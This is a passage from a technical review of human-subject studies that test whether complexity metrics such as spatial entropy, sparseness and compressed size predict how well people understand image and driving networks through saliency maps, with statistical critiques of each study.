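The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or trust. The confidence intervals exclude large differences, but a gap of about a third of a point on the five-point scale is still possible. The groups did differ in performance, which ratings alone would not have shown. Participants with Grad-CAM estimated the accuracy significantly better than both other groups and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group.

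Participants' ratings of their own understanding were also high relative to their performance. After two practice rounds, 96% agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use saliency maps to evaluate a classifier, but they then got more than a third of their predictions wrong, compared with the half expected from random guessing.

Grad-CAM's lead may come partly from the way the team displayed the maps. They laid Grad-CAM's colours over the clearly visible photograph, showed LIME's patches over a faint one, and gave Guided Backpropagation no background. The original photograph appeared above each map, but only the Grad-CAM group could see at a glance what each bright area covered. The study also had no group without maps, so it can rank the three methods but can't show that any of them taught people something they would not have guessed from the photographs.

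The methods ranked differently on the metrics than in the human results. The team computed seven metrics: three for faithfulness, one for how much a map changes when the picture changes slightly, one for localisation, and spatial entropy and "Sparseness" for complexity. Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven, including entropy. If the maps have 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for this classifier, and the entropies use natural logarithms, the effective number of positions is about 10,900 for Guided Backpropagation, 24,700 for LIME and 36,100 (72% of the frame) for Grad-CAM. People performed best with Grad-CAM, which had the least concentrated maps.

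Guided Backpropagation also did badly in the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, where its maps hardly changed when the weights in the network's higher layers were randomised. An engineer who chose a method by these seven metrics might well have picked one whose maps depend little on what those layers have learned. Still, the comparison covers only three methods, and they differ in much more than entropy. The disagreement shows that the lowest entropy doesn't guarantee the best performance, but it is weak evidence of how the two are usually related.

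### What the signs mean

To get more than three data points, Kares and colleagues also looked within each group. They asked whether people estimated the accuracy better for classes whose maps scored better on a metric. For each method and metric they fitted a regression of the form

$$e_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta\, m_j + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the error of participant $i$ on class $j$ in percentage points, $m_j$ is the average metric score of the three maps for that class, $u_i$ allows some participants to be better than others overall, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is what remains. The coefficient $\beta$ is the change in error that goes with a rise of one unit in the metric. Asterisks mark the coefficients that the team reports as significant at the 5% level.

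| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial entropy | −15.26* | 9.03* | −1.38 |
| "Sparseness" | 13.97 | −46.33* | −13.33* |

The outcome is an error, so a positive coefficient for entropy means that people did worse with more diffuse maps, as we would expect if low entropy indicated a better map. The coefficient is positive for Guided Backpropagation but negative for Grad-CAM, where people did better with more diffuse maps. For LIME, entropy and error were hardly related.

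The coefficients imply that halving the effective number of positions, which lowers the entropy by 0.69, is associated with an error about 6 points smaller for Guided Backpropagation and about 11 points larger for Grad-CAM. Both changes are bigger than the differences of 2 to 3 points between the map methods themselves.

The paper's results section lists entropy with Guided Backpropagation under both the expected and the unexpected findings, but a single coefficient can't be both. In both the table and the later discussion, the unexpected result belongs to Grad-CAM, and the signs of the coefficients support this.

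A more serious problem is that Kares and colleagues may have interpreted Sparseness scores backwards. They treat a low score as the sign of a concise map and describe the metric as evaluating the number of non-zero values. But they computed it with Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, whose Sparseness measure appears to be the Gini index, on which a high score means a sparse map.

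The published Sparseness averages fit a Gini index much better than a share of non-zero pixels. Guided Backpropagation has the lowest entropy and the highest Sparseness, and Grad-CAM has the highest entropy and the lowest Sparseness, so the two metrics completely contradict each other if low is good on both, but completely agree if high Sparseness means sparse. The scores can't be shares of non-zero pixels, at least for maps of 224 by 224. If only 43% of the pixels in Grad-CAM's maps were above zero, their entropy could be at most $\ln(0.43 \times 50{,}176) \approx 9.98$, but the paper reports 10.49. A Gini index of 0.43 is about what one would expect at that entropy. A map of random brightness values has an effective share of 82% and a Gini index of one third, and Grad-CAM's maps are a little sparser, at 72% and 0.43.

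If this is right, the two "unexpected" results for Sparseness are what we should expect. The negative coefficients mean that people's errors were smaller for classes with sparser maps, with both Guided Backpropagation and LIME. A rise of 0.1 in the index is associated with an error 4.6 points smaller for Guided Backpropagation and 1.3 points smaller for LIME.

The paper reports 12 significant results across all seven metrics, 5 of them in the expected direction. The correction raises that to 7. Kares and colleagues conclude that complexity metrics are mostly not aligned with human understanding, and that developers might have to choose between the two. Sparseness was their main evidence for this within the groups, but with the correction it is evidence against it. Sparseness, deletion (a faithfulness metric) and the localisation metric are now the only three metrics whose significant results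 were all in the expected direction.

But the correction also weakens the case for sparsity when methods are compared. Grad-CAM, which gave the best human performance, had been reported as having the best Sparseness score and now has the worst. Guided Backpropagation now comes first on five of the seven metrics instead of four. These changes slightly strengthen the paper's broader conclusion that metrics and human performance differ on which map method is best.

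The opposite signs for entropy remain puzzling. Greater concentration went with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps were already the most concentrated, and with worse estimates for Grad-CAM, whose maps were the most diffuse. This is the reverse of what we would expect if there were a best level of entropy, with maps above it too diffuse and maps below it too sparse. Either the same change in entropy means something different to viewers of a speckled outline and of a soft blob, or the coefficients reflect something other than the maps.

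### Twelve classes

There is good reason to suspect that the regressions overstate the strength of the evidence. All participants in a group saw the same maps, so each regression has only 12 different metric scores, even though it uses more than 600 estimates. The model allows for differences between participants, but it has no random effect for class to capture differences between classes. It therefore treats the 55 or so answers about one class as 55 separate pieces of evidence on the effect of that class's entropy.

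Suppose participants ignore the maps and answer 75% for every class. Their error will be 5 points for a class on which the network reaches 80%, and 35 points for a class on which it reaches 40%. If the difficult class consists of small objects, its maps may also be sparser. The regression will then associate sparse maps with poor understanding, although no one used a map. If the difficult classes were instead cluttered scenes with diffuse maps, the association would have the opposite sign.

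The effect on significance can be large. If a share $\rho$ of the variation in errors comes from the classes and $n$ people answer about each class, the variance of the coefficient is about $1 + (n-1)\rho$ times the variance under the model's assumptions. With 55 people and a share of one tenth, this factor is 6.4, so the true standard error is about two and a half times the reported one. Many of the coefficients marked with asterisks might no longer be significant with the larger standard error. With 12 classes, the correlation between a metric and the average error per class must reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level.

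This objection applies equally to results for and against entropy. The sparseness results had the wrong sign, but that doesn't make them good evidence for the proxy, because they rest on the same 12 classes. The comparison of average human performance between methods is more reliable because every group judged the same classes, though a different 12 classes might have given a different gap.

Kares and colleagues also used a single classifier, so their data can help determine whether sparser maps of one network are easier to use, but not whether a network with sparser maps is easier to understand.

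### Sparser maps and higher ratings

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) varied the network and kept the map method fixed, as driving researchers do when they compare networks. However, they collected ratings and did not test understanding.

They trained a classifier in three ways. The first was ordinary training, and the second was adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures with small changes chosen to make it fail. For the third, they added a step that slightly blurs the feature maps of the adversarially trained network. They then made plain gradient maps for pictures from CIFAR-10 and from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing.

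Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated the maps from 1 to 5 on whether they gave enough information to understand the decision ("sufficiency") and whether they made the students trust the classification. The students did not know which network each map came from. Finally, they saw the three maps of a picture side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

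| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index, Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gini index, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The ordinary network had by far the least sparse maps and the lowest ratings. This is some of the best evidence that a sparsity score can follow people's opinions of maps, at least when the difference in sparsity is large. The score does not follow opinions of the other two networks. Their Gini indices are nearly equal, with the blurred network's very slightly lower, yet students chose the blurred network's maps more than twice as often. The index also does not reflect the gain in sufficiency of 0.34 points, which was over a third of the gain from ordinary to adversarial training.

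The students' comments suggest why. They often described the ordinary maps as "too noisy" and the adversarial ones as "sharper but incomplete", missing structure around the object. They praised the blurred network's maps for matching the object better. The Gini index detects noise, which spreads brightness over the picture, but it can't measure completeness because it does not account for which pixels are bright.

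Bhusal and colleagues attribute the improvement from blurring to stability, which they measure by how much a map changes relative to the network's output, with lower scores being better. Blurring did make the adversarial network's maps more stable, though on CIFAR-10 the score only fell from 2.55 to 2.54. But the ordinary network's maps were the most stable on both datasets, and people liked them least. The students also saw maps for single pictures, so they could not judge how a map would change if the picture changed.

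The higher ratings do not necessarily reflect better understanding. Trust rose by about a point from ordinary to adversarial training, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from about 90% to 80% in both collections. On pictures altered to fool the network, accuracy rose from 10% or less to between 54% and 68%. The extra trust was therefore justified for someone worried about manipulated pictures, but not for someone who wanted ordinary pictures classified correctly. The ratings do not show whether the students knew which kind of network they were looking at.

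As in the AEGIS survey, three networks are too few to rule out luck, because a metric unrelated to people's opinions would rank the ordinary network last one time in three.

### Small files and quick recognition

File size may track what people see as clutter better than the Gini index does. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) used it to measure visual complexity in *SketchXplain*, citing a 2015 study by Machado and colleagues as evidence that JPEG file size agrees with how complex people find an image. They tested what participants could do with the images, which helps separate low complexity from usefulness, but did not ask them how complex the images looked.

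They studied a network that recognises facial expressions and compared five ways of explaining its output: a Grad-CAM map, the photograph with the less important areas masked out, a simple outline of the face, a sketch by an existing program, and a sketch by their own program, SketchXplain, which draws the lines that matter for the predicted expression. They measured complexity by file size in JPEG XL, a newer image format, and by local entropy, which is histogram entropy computed within small blocks of the image.

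The saliency maps had the smallest files but higher local entropy than the line drawings. This is probably because a soft blob fades through many shades, which compress well but raise the entropy within a block, while most blocks of a line drawing are blank. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics are inconsistent.

In the main experiment, 176 people saw each image for a fraction of a second, mostly between 33 and 167 milliseconds, and then had to name the expression and the facial movements that indicated it, such as a raised brow. People did worst on both tasks with the saliency maps, which had the smallest files. Extra time helped people name the expression with every other kind of image, but not with saliency maps.

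This comparison is unfair to saliency maps in one respect. Researchers usually lay the map over the picture, but here it appeared on an empty background, so people couldn't see whether a blob lay on the mouth or the eyebrow. The masked photograph, which shows the face, was more complex than the map alone by every measure and had one of the largest files, but it gave better results. Selecting explanations by small file size would therefore have removed the context that people needed.

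The task also did not measure understanding as this report uses the term. Participants named the expression that the image conveyed, and the team scored their answers against the network's label. Participants did not have to predict what the network would do with a new face or when it would fail. A viewer could correctly read "angry" from an explanation and still not know how the network confuses anger with disgust.

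In a smaller study, the team interviewed ten people without medical training about a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. This time they laid the explanations over the photographs. Participants still found the saliency maps less helpful than the line drawings, because the blurred shapes hid the exact border of the mole, and an irregular border is one of the warning signs. The two kinds of sketch helped them think about irregular borders and uneven colour but took more effort. One participant said the sketches' lines were more complex than the plain outline and took time to understand. Ten interviews can't establish how common this is, but they show that people can learn more from an explanation even when they find it harder to understand.

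Simpler images helped only when they were shown for 33 milliseconds. People then named the expression significantly better from the outline or the SketchXplain drawing than from the full photograph, which had too much detail to take in. With longer displays, people did best with the photograph. Even a one-second glance by a safety driver is about thirty times as long as the 33-millisecond display.

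## Experiments comparing whole networks

Most experiments with human participants, including that of Kares and colleagues, compare ways of explaining a single network. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) does the same, and likewise found that metrics computed without people did not reflect what helped people. File size could help an engineer choose a map method for one network and still be useless for choosing between two driving networks. A network's maps can be sparse because it relies on a few clear cues or because it misses half the scene.

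The studies by Bhusal et al. and Zhuang et al. each compared only three networks and collected ratings. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) compared six networks, tested what people understood, and related the results to the compressed size of the heatmaps.

### A test that people could pass by elimination

These experiments built on *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), which tested how well people understand the units of nine image networks, such as the individual feature maps of a convolutional layer. For each of 767 units, crowd workers saw nine pictures that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new pictures activates it more. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time, and their accuracy hardly differed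 between networks.

However, the new pictures were among the most extreme in the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues instead used slightly less extreme pictures, at the 99th percentile of activation, performance dropped sharply.

Colin and colleagues point out another weakness. If the weakly activating pictures all show corn and one of the new pictures shows corn, a participant can choose the other one without knowing what the unit responds to. To measure this, they replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% and 53.6% for the networks ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, respectively.

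In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but subtracting each network's baseline leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order. This correction is crude, since people may rely less on elimination when the good examples are informative, but a gap of three points clearly can't be trusted.

### Six networks and two tasks

Colin and colleagues used six vision transformers in their main experiment. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled photographs. The other four, each about the size of ViT-B, are foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets for reuse in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

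A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the team trained a sparse autoencoder for each network. This is an additional network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing. Each autoencoder had 7,680 features (3,840 for ViT-S), of which only 38 could be active at any one patch of the image. The team used the same 559 photographs for every network and selected the three features that mattered most to classifying each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network.

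Participants learned about a feature from a synthetic picture that activates it, nine photographs, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, which hides random parts of a picture and records how the network's response changes. Participants saw no weakly activating pictures, which could have helped them rule out wrong guesses. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

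The team scored each click against the heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels no brighter than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same share for a pixel of average brightness. The score, called localizability, is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2mm] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A click on the brightest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average brightness scores 0.5, which the paper treats as chance. But random clicks average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels darker than the mean. This is 0.5 only when half the pixels are darker, and falls to 0.35 on a sparse map where 80% are. Because random clicks score lower on sparse maps, this flaw is unlikely to explain why networks with sparse maps scored well.

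The descriptions received two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description matches the regions where the feature is active, measured with CLIP, which compares text with images. Unrelated text and images score about 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, measured with a language network.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
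|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability (%) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. It stayed first when the team rescored the clicks with a different heatmap method, although DINOv3 and CLIP then overtook ViT-S. ViT-B also ranked above the four foundation models when six other image-and-text networks were used as judges, a useful check because using CLIP to judge descriptions of its own features looks risky.

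### Compressibility and sparsity across the six networks

The team used the Hoyer measure for how concentrated the heatmaps were, and compressed size divided by raw size for how compressible they were. They averaged both over the nine heatmaps of each feature and then over the features of each network. A negative correlation in the first row below means that people better understood the networks whose heatmaps compressed more.

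| | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed size | −0.64 (p = 0.169) | −0.52 (p = 0.289) | −0.88 (p = 0.021) |
| Hoyer measure | 0.91 (p = 0.011) | 0.99 (p < 0.001) | 0.82 (p = 0.048) |

All six correlations have the sign supporters of these proxies would predict. For compressed size, only the correlation with agreement is statistically significant. Colin and colleagues use compressibility to supplement the Hoyer measure because it also reflects whether the bright pixels lie together. But since a completely even map also compresses very well, they call compressibility "on its own, an incomplete proxy for locality". They describe the compression as both JPEG and lossless, but ordinary JPEG is lossy, so the exact format is unclear. They do not report spatial entropy, so the evidence for it is indirect and relies on entropy usually agreeing with other measures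 of concentration.

The Hoyer results are the best evidence so far that a number computed from heatmaps can track what people understand across different networks. Colin and colleagues' explanation is that a small bright area gives viewers something definite to look at, while a diffuse one leaves them to guess what the highlighted regions have in common.

Some of the correlation with localizability could come from the scoring, because the team used RISE maps both to measure sparsity and to judge whether a click was right. If a feature responds weakly all over a picture, the brightest point on its map may be partly noise from the random masks, and even someone who understood the feature would then miss that point. Agreement between descriptions is scored without the heatmaps, so it does not have this problem, and it still correlates with the Hoyer measure.

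### What six networks can show

With six networks, a correlation must reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The two non-significant results for compressed size are therefore not evidence that it fails as a proxy. The approximate 95% confidence interval for its correlation with localizability runs from −0.96 to 0.36, so compressed size could be an almost perfect proxy or could correlate moderately in the wrong direction.

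The significant result is weak too. The published p values match the standard formula for a single correlation among six networks, so the team did not correct them for multiple tests. Correcting only for the three tests of compressed size multiplies the p value by three, from 0.021 to 0.063. But the paper relates eleven properties of the networks to the three measures of understanding, which makes 33 tests. If we correct for all 33 the same way, only the correlation between the Hoyer measure and plausibility remains significant. Localizability, plausibility and agreement are strongly correlated, so this correction is strict, and the three Hoyer results are not independent confirmations.

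The paper calls these Spearman correlations, which compare only rank orders. With six networks and no ties, a Spearman correlation can be 0.886 or 0.943 but nothing in between, so 0.91 is impossible, as are −0.64 and −0.52. The reported values are probably Pearson correlations, which one or two outlying networks can change a lot.

A more basic problem is that the networks differ in many ways at once. In the published scores, whether a network learned from labelled photographs correlates at 0.69 with localizability, 0.87 with plausibility and 0.94 with agreement. This yes-or-no variable contains no information about the heatmaps, yet it correlates more strongly than compressed size with all three. Another property, how closely a network's representation of broad similarities between objects matches people's, correlates at 0.84 to 0.85. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six networks are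 too few to separate such influences.

Testing features within one network would remove many of these differences. The team tested almost 6,000 features but correlated sparsity only with the averages for each network. Zimmermann and colleagues studied single units with human participants and found no reliable relation between how well people understood a unit and either the local contrast or the sparseness of its activation maps. For contrast, the rank correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. However, their participants never saw the activation maps, so sparse maps may still help people who look at them, even if sparseness doesn't indicate that a unit is easier to understand.

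Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also report a negative result for features from sparse autoencoders. Common metrics, including sparsity, did not correlate with one another or with an automated interpretability score that the team had checked in a user study. But sparsity in that paper means that few features are active at once, so we can infer little from it about how much of the picture any one feature covers.

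### Confidence without understanding

People were most confident about DINOv2, at 3.68 out of 5, though it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. An engineer who chose a network by confidence would have picked one of the two that people understood least. If she also judged proxy metrics by confidence, a metric that correctly ranked DINOv2 near the bottom for understanding would seem to fail, and one that ranked it first would seem to work.

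The mismatch comes mostly from DINOv2. The published averages give a rank correlation between confidence and localizability of 0.09 across all six networks, and 0.9 without DINOv2. The averages lie within a third of a point of one another, so small changes could reorder them. In the earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues, more confident answers were more often correct for almost all networks when the examples were real photographs, but for at most two networks when they were synthetic.

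Ratings can therefore be a reasonable guide for most networks and still be badly wrong for one, and nothing in the ratings shows which one. A proxy validated only against ratings could be wrong in the same way.

### An automated measure checked against people

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, validated a proxy on a task with right and wrong answers. Their Machine Interpretability Score has software do the earlier two-picture task, an idea that Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had also tried. The software uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that its developers tuned to match human judgements. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity of a new picture $q$ to a set of examples $E$, with $+$ for strongly and $-$ for weakly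 activating pictures. The probability of a correct choice is

$$P = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is a constant that the team set using 5% of the units with human data. The score is the average of $P$ over 20 tasks.

The score correlated with human performance at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by noise in the human data. To test the score's predictions, the team picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks, and gave the task to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen ones, and worst on the low-scoring ones.

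The team also tried LPIPS, an older similarity measure, in place of DreamSim. The correlation across networks was still 0.98, but the correlation across single units fell to about 0.5. A much poorer proxy can therefore look just as good when the comparison uses only network averages. The Hoyer correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 also come from network averages, and from fewer networks, so they do not show that sparsity can identify which features people understand.

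Entropy and file size have not been validated in a comparable way. There is also less reason to expect them to match human judgement, since the automated score comes from software that does the same task as the participants and includes a model of how people see similarity. But the software can also choose by elimination, which is a weakness of the task. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that designers who optimise for the automated score might produce networks that score very well but that people still can't understand.

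### From image features to driving maps

A heatmap in Colin and colleagues' experiment shows where one internal feature responds. A driving network's saliency map usually shows what matters to the steering or the planned path, so it combines many features. Suppose one network uses separate, compact features for lane lines, brake lights and pedestrians. Each feature may be easy to understand, but the steering map will cover much of the street. Another network steers by the left lane line alone, so its steering map is much sparser. The second network would score better on spatial entropy, but the Hoyer result gives no reason to expect people to understand it better. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's training method similarly pushed each feature map towards its own region while the combined heatmap grew.

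The tasks also differ. Someone who can click on the brake lights and write "red lights on the back of cars" has understood a feature, but may not know how strongly it affects braking or what happens when the lights are dirty. Predicting the car's behaviour also requires knowing how the network combines its features. The photographs came from ImageNet, where one object often dominates the picture, whereas a driving feature may appropriately respond in several places at once, such as at every lane marking in view.

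A sparsity result for RISE maps may also fail to hold for attention weights, which many driving papers show instead. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes features of a vision transformer whose strongest activations scatter across the image, and warns that the patches where a feature activates most strongly are not necessarily the ones that cause the activation. RISE avoids this particular problem by hiding parts of the input.

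The results apply most directly to an engineer who inspects a driving network's features one by one, using heatmaps made by hiding parts of the camera image. Some driving systems already use foundation models as their visual component, so the features she inspects might resemble those in the experiment. In that case, she could reasonably use the Hoyer measure to make a first guess about which of several networks has features she can learn to recognise.

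## Human studies of explanations for driving and control

No published driving study appears to have related the entropy or file size of saliency maps to how well people understand the network. The closest evidence comes from a group at Nagoya University, who trained driving networks to produce simpler maps and showed the maps to people with driving licences.

### The Nagoya tests

The group's networks predict which actions are possible rather than a steering angle. The group trained them on 500 two-frame clips of city and residential streets, each labelled with whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right. For example, a scene with a vehicle close by on the right and free road elsewhere is labelled yes for accelerating and steering left, and no for steering right. The group chose this format because drivers often have several correct options, but a recording shows only the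 one they took.

*More Persuasive Explanation Method for End-to-End Driving Models* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2023) introduced two tasks for human participants. For heatmap satisfaction, participants see a clip with its map and rate the map from 1 (hard to trust) to 5 (easy to trust). For driving action reproduction, the researchers divide the image into 8 by 8 cells and grey out all but the cell the map ranks highest. The participant says which of the three driving actions are available. The researchers then uncover the next three cells one by one, and finally the whole image, repeating the question each time. The score measures how well a participant's answers for the partial images match their own answers for the whole image. It is the average of the F1 scores for the three actions, where F1 is 100% for perfect agreement and falls with every "available" that is missing or wrongly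 added.

Eight people used these tasks to compare Grad-CAM with object-level maps, which are perturbation maps made by covering one object's bounding box at a time, instead of a fixed patch, and giving the whole box a single colour. The object-level maps did better on both tasks for all three image networks. The study also included three simple models that received a list of objects instead of an image. These models predicted the available actions much less accurately than the image networks, yet people found their maps about as convincing, or slightly more so.

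A year later, *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) added two more pixel-level methods and a perturbation test of faithfulness. The test measures how similar the network's output remains after perturbation, so a lower score is better. Five people took part, and at least three judged each item.

| Measure | Network | Gradient map | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Object-level |
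|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (lower is better) | LRCN-18 | 44.3 | 41.1 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| | LRCN-50 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 42.2 | 40.0 |
| | 3D-CNN | 39.4 | 38.6 | 39.0 | 33.4 |
| Action reproduction (%) | LRCN-18 | 72.6 | 73.7 | 73.1 | 74.6 |
| | LRCN-50 | 73.5 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 75.1 |
| | 3D-CNN | 73.0 | 73.9 | 72.5 | 75.7 |
| Heatmap satisfaction (1 to 5) | LRCN-18 | 3.43 | 3.25 | 3.31 | 4.20 |
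| | LRCN-50 | 2.99 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 3.52 |
| | 3D-CNN | 3.24 | 3.20 | 3.17 | 3.82 |

Object-level maps came first in every row. People rated them 0.5 to 0.8 points above the best pixel-level map, a clear gap on a five-point scale. In action reproduction, their lead was only 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be noise with five participants.

Across all 12 combinations of network and method, satisfaction ratings and action reproduction have a correlation of 0.69. Without the object-level maps, the correlation drops to 0.22, so among ordinary saliency maps, satisfaction is only weakly related to how well people did on action reproduction. The networks also rank differently on the two measures. People rated LRCN-18's maps highest with every method, but LRCN-18 came last on action reproduction with gradient maps and object-level maps.

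The success of object-level maps is not evidence for sparsity. In a crowded scene the coloured boxes can fill about 60% of the image, and their spatial entropy could well be higher than that of a speckled gradient map, though the Nagoya group did not measure it. Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason for the high ratings. Covering a large box tends to change the output more than covering a small one, and large objects are usually close to the car, where people expect danger. An object-level map may look sensible partly because of how the method works. The faithfulness result has a similar weakness, which the paper acknowledges, because both the method and the test work by covering parts of the image.

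### Whose action do people reproduce?

Action reproduction compares participants' answers only with their own answers for the whole image. The network's output does not enter the score, so the test does not measure whether people can predict the network. For the network that brakes when the dashboard lamp is on, a faithful map would uncover the lamp. It would score badly because participants could not tell from the lamp whether the road ahead was free. An unfaithful map that uncovered the pedestrian would score well.

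The scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. In the dataset, accelerating is possible in 450 of the 500 scenes, steering left in 175 and steering right in 205. Someone who said every action was available in every scene would score about 68% against these labels. In their first study, Zhang and colleagues told participants to treat grey areas as empty, so participants shown an entirely grey picture would have reason to give that answer. If the participants' answers for the whole images have a similar mix, the scores of 72 to 76% in the table are only 4 to 8 points above the score expected for a blank picture.

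The task is also poorly suited to testing entropy, because participants see at most four of the 64 cells, whatever the map looks like. A map with nearly all its weight on those four cells produces the same picture as one that gives them only slightly more weight than the rest, although their entropies are very different. The task can therefore test whether a map ranks the right places highest, but not whether concentrating its weight helps a viewer.

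### Training a network for simpler maps

*Toward Explainable End-to-End Driving Models via Simplified Objectification Constraints* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024), the group's most relevant paper, argues that complicated maps mislead people. In its example, a network makes a wrong prediction because of a distant vehicle on the right. The map highlights this vehicle along with many others, including a close one on the left that any driver would watch. Viewers notice the close vehicle, approve of the map and miss the cause of the error.

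To prevent this, the researchers added a training term that rewards a large difference between important and unimportant objects. They keep the pixels whose importance is at least 0.5 and call this region $P$. The importance of an object $o$ with bounding box $M_o$ is the overlap of the two areas divided by the total area they cover, and the simplification degree is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of these values over all objects in the scene:

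$$I(o) = \frac{|P \cap M_o|}{|P \cup M_o|}, \qquad SD = 100\,\sigma\big(\{I(o)\}\big)$$

In a scene with ten non-overlapping objects of equal size, a map that exactly covers one object has a simplification degree of 30. The value falls to 20 for a map that covers two, 10 for five, and zero for all ten. A bright patch in the sky also scores zero because it touches no object. This improves on spatial entropy, which doesn't depend on whether a patch covers sky or a pedestrian. But simplification degree doesn't depend on which object the map covers, so a parked car and a child in the road count the same.

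Five people with driving licences saw maps from four networks: one without additions, one with attention, one with attention that also learned where objects are, and one with the simplicity term as well. They did not know what the networks had predicted. For scenes where the prediction was correct, the maps of the simplified network came first on both heatmap satisfaction and action reproduction. The paper also defines a deceptive level,

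$$\text{deceptive level} = \frac{\text{satisfaction when the prediction is wrong}}{\text{satisfaction when the prediction is correct}},$$

and the simplified network had the lowest. People liked its maps less when it was wrong, as they should.

This is the best driving evidence in favour of simple maps. The two networks that learned object locations put a similar share of their weight on objects, so comparing them comes fairly close to isolating the effect of simplicity. The study also partly answers whether simpler maps let people reproduce the network's action. The researchers required participants' answers for the whole image to match the dataset's labels, so when the network was also right, participants who reproduced their own answer also reproduced the network's. But the paper does not report whether participants could reproduce the network's action when its prediction was wrong, so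 it does not show whether simpler maps help people foresee the network's mistakes.

The deceptive level comes closer to measuring whether people notice mistakes, but scene difficulty may distort it. A network probably makes more errors in crowded or dark scenes, where people may dislike any map. The deceptive level is also a ratio of two averages, so it doesn't show how many individual errors a viewer would catch. Four networks are too few to rule out chance, and the paper does not relate simplification degree to ratings across individual maps.

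A saliency map for acceleration may be explaining an output that hardly ever changes. The simplified network's F1 score for acceleration is 94.5%, while a program that always answered "available" would get 94.7%. For steering left and right, the network scores 11 and 7 points higher than such a program, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless hope their automatic measures could one day replace human experiments. Their follow-up, *CROCODILE* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024), uses the share of a map's weight that falls on objects as an "objective" measure of how persuasive the map is, alongside ratings from five people. In the paper on simpler maps, Zhang and colleagues suggest that simplicity could be a drawback in driving tasks where every object matters, because a network that considers all the objects might predict more accurately than the simplified one, though it would be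 harder to explain.

### A second hazard below the threshold

A simple map can mislead even when only two objects matter. Suppose a cyclist is crossing from the right while a van pulls out on the left, and a network computes its braking as

$$b = 1 - (1-c)(1-v),$$

where $c = 0.9$ is the danger from the cyclist and $v = 0.8$ the danger from the van. The braking is then 0.98. If a researcher masks the cyclist it falls to 0.80, a change of 0.18, and if she masks the van it falls to 0.90, a change of 0.08. The network uses both, but an honest perturbation map shows the van at less than half the brightness of the cyclist.

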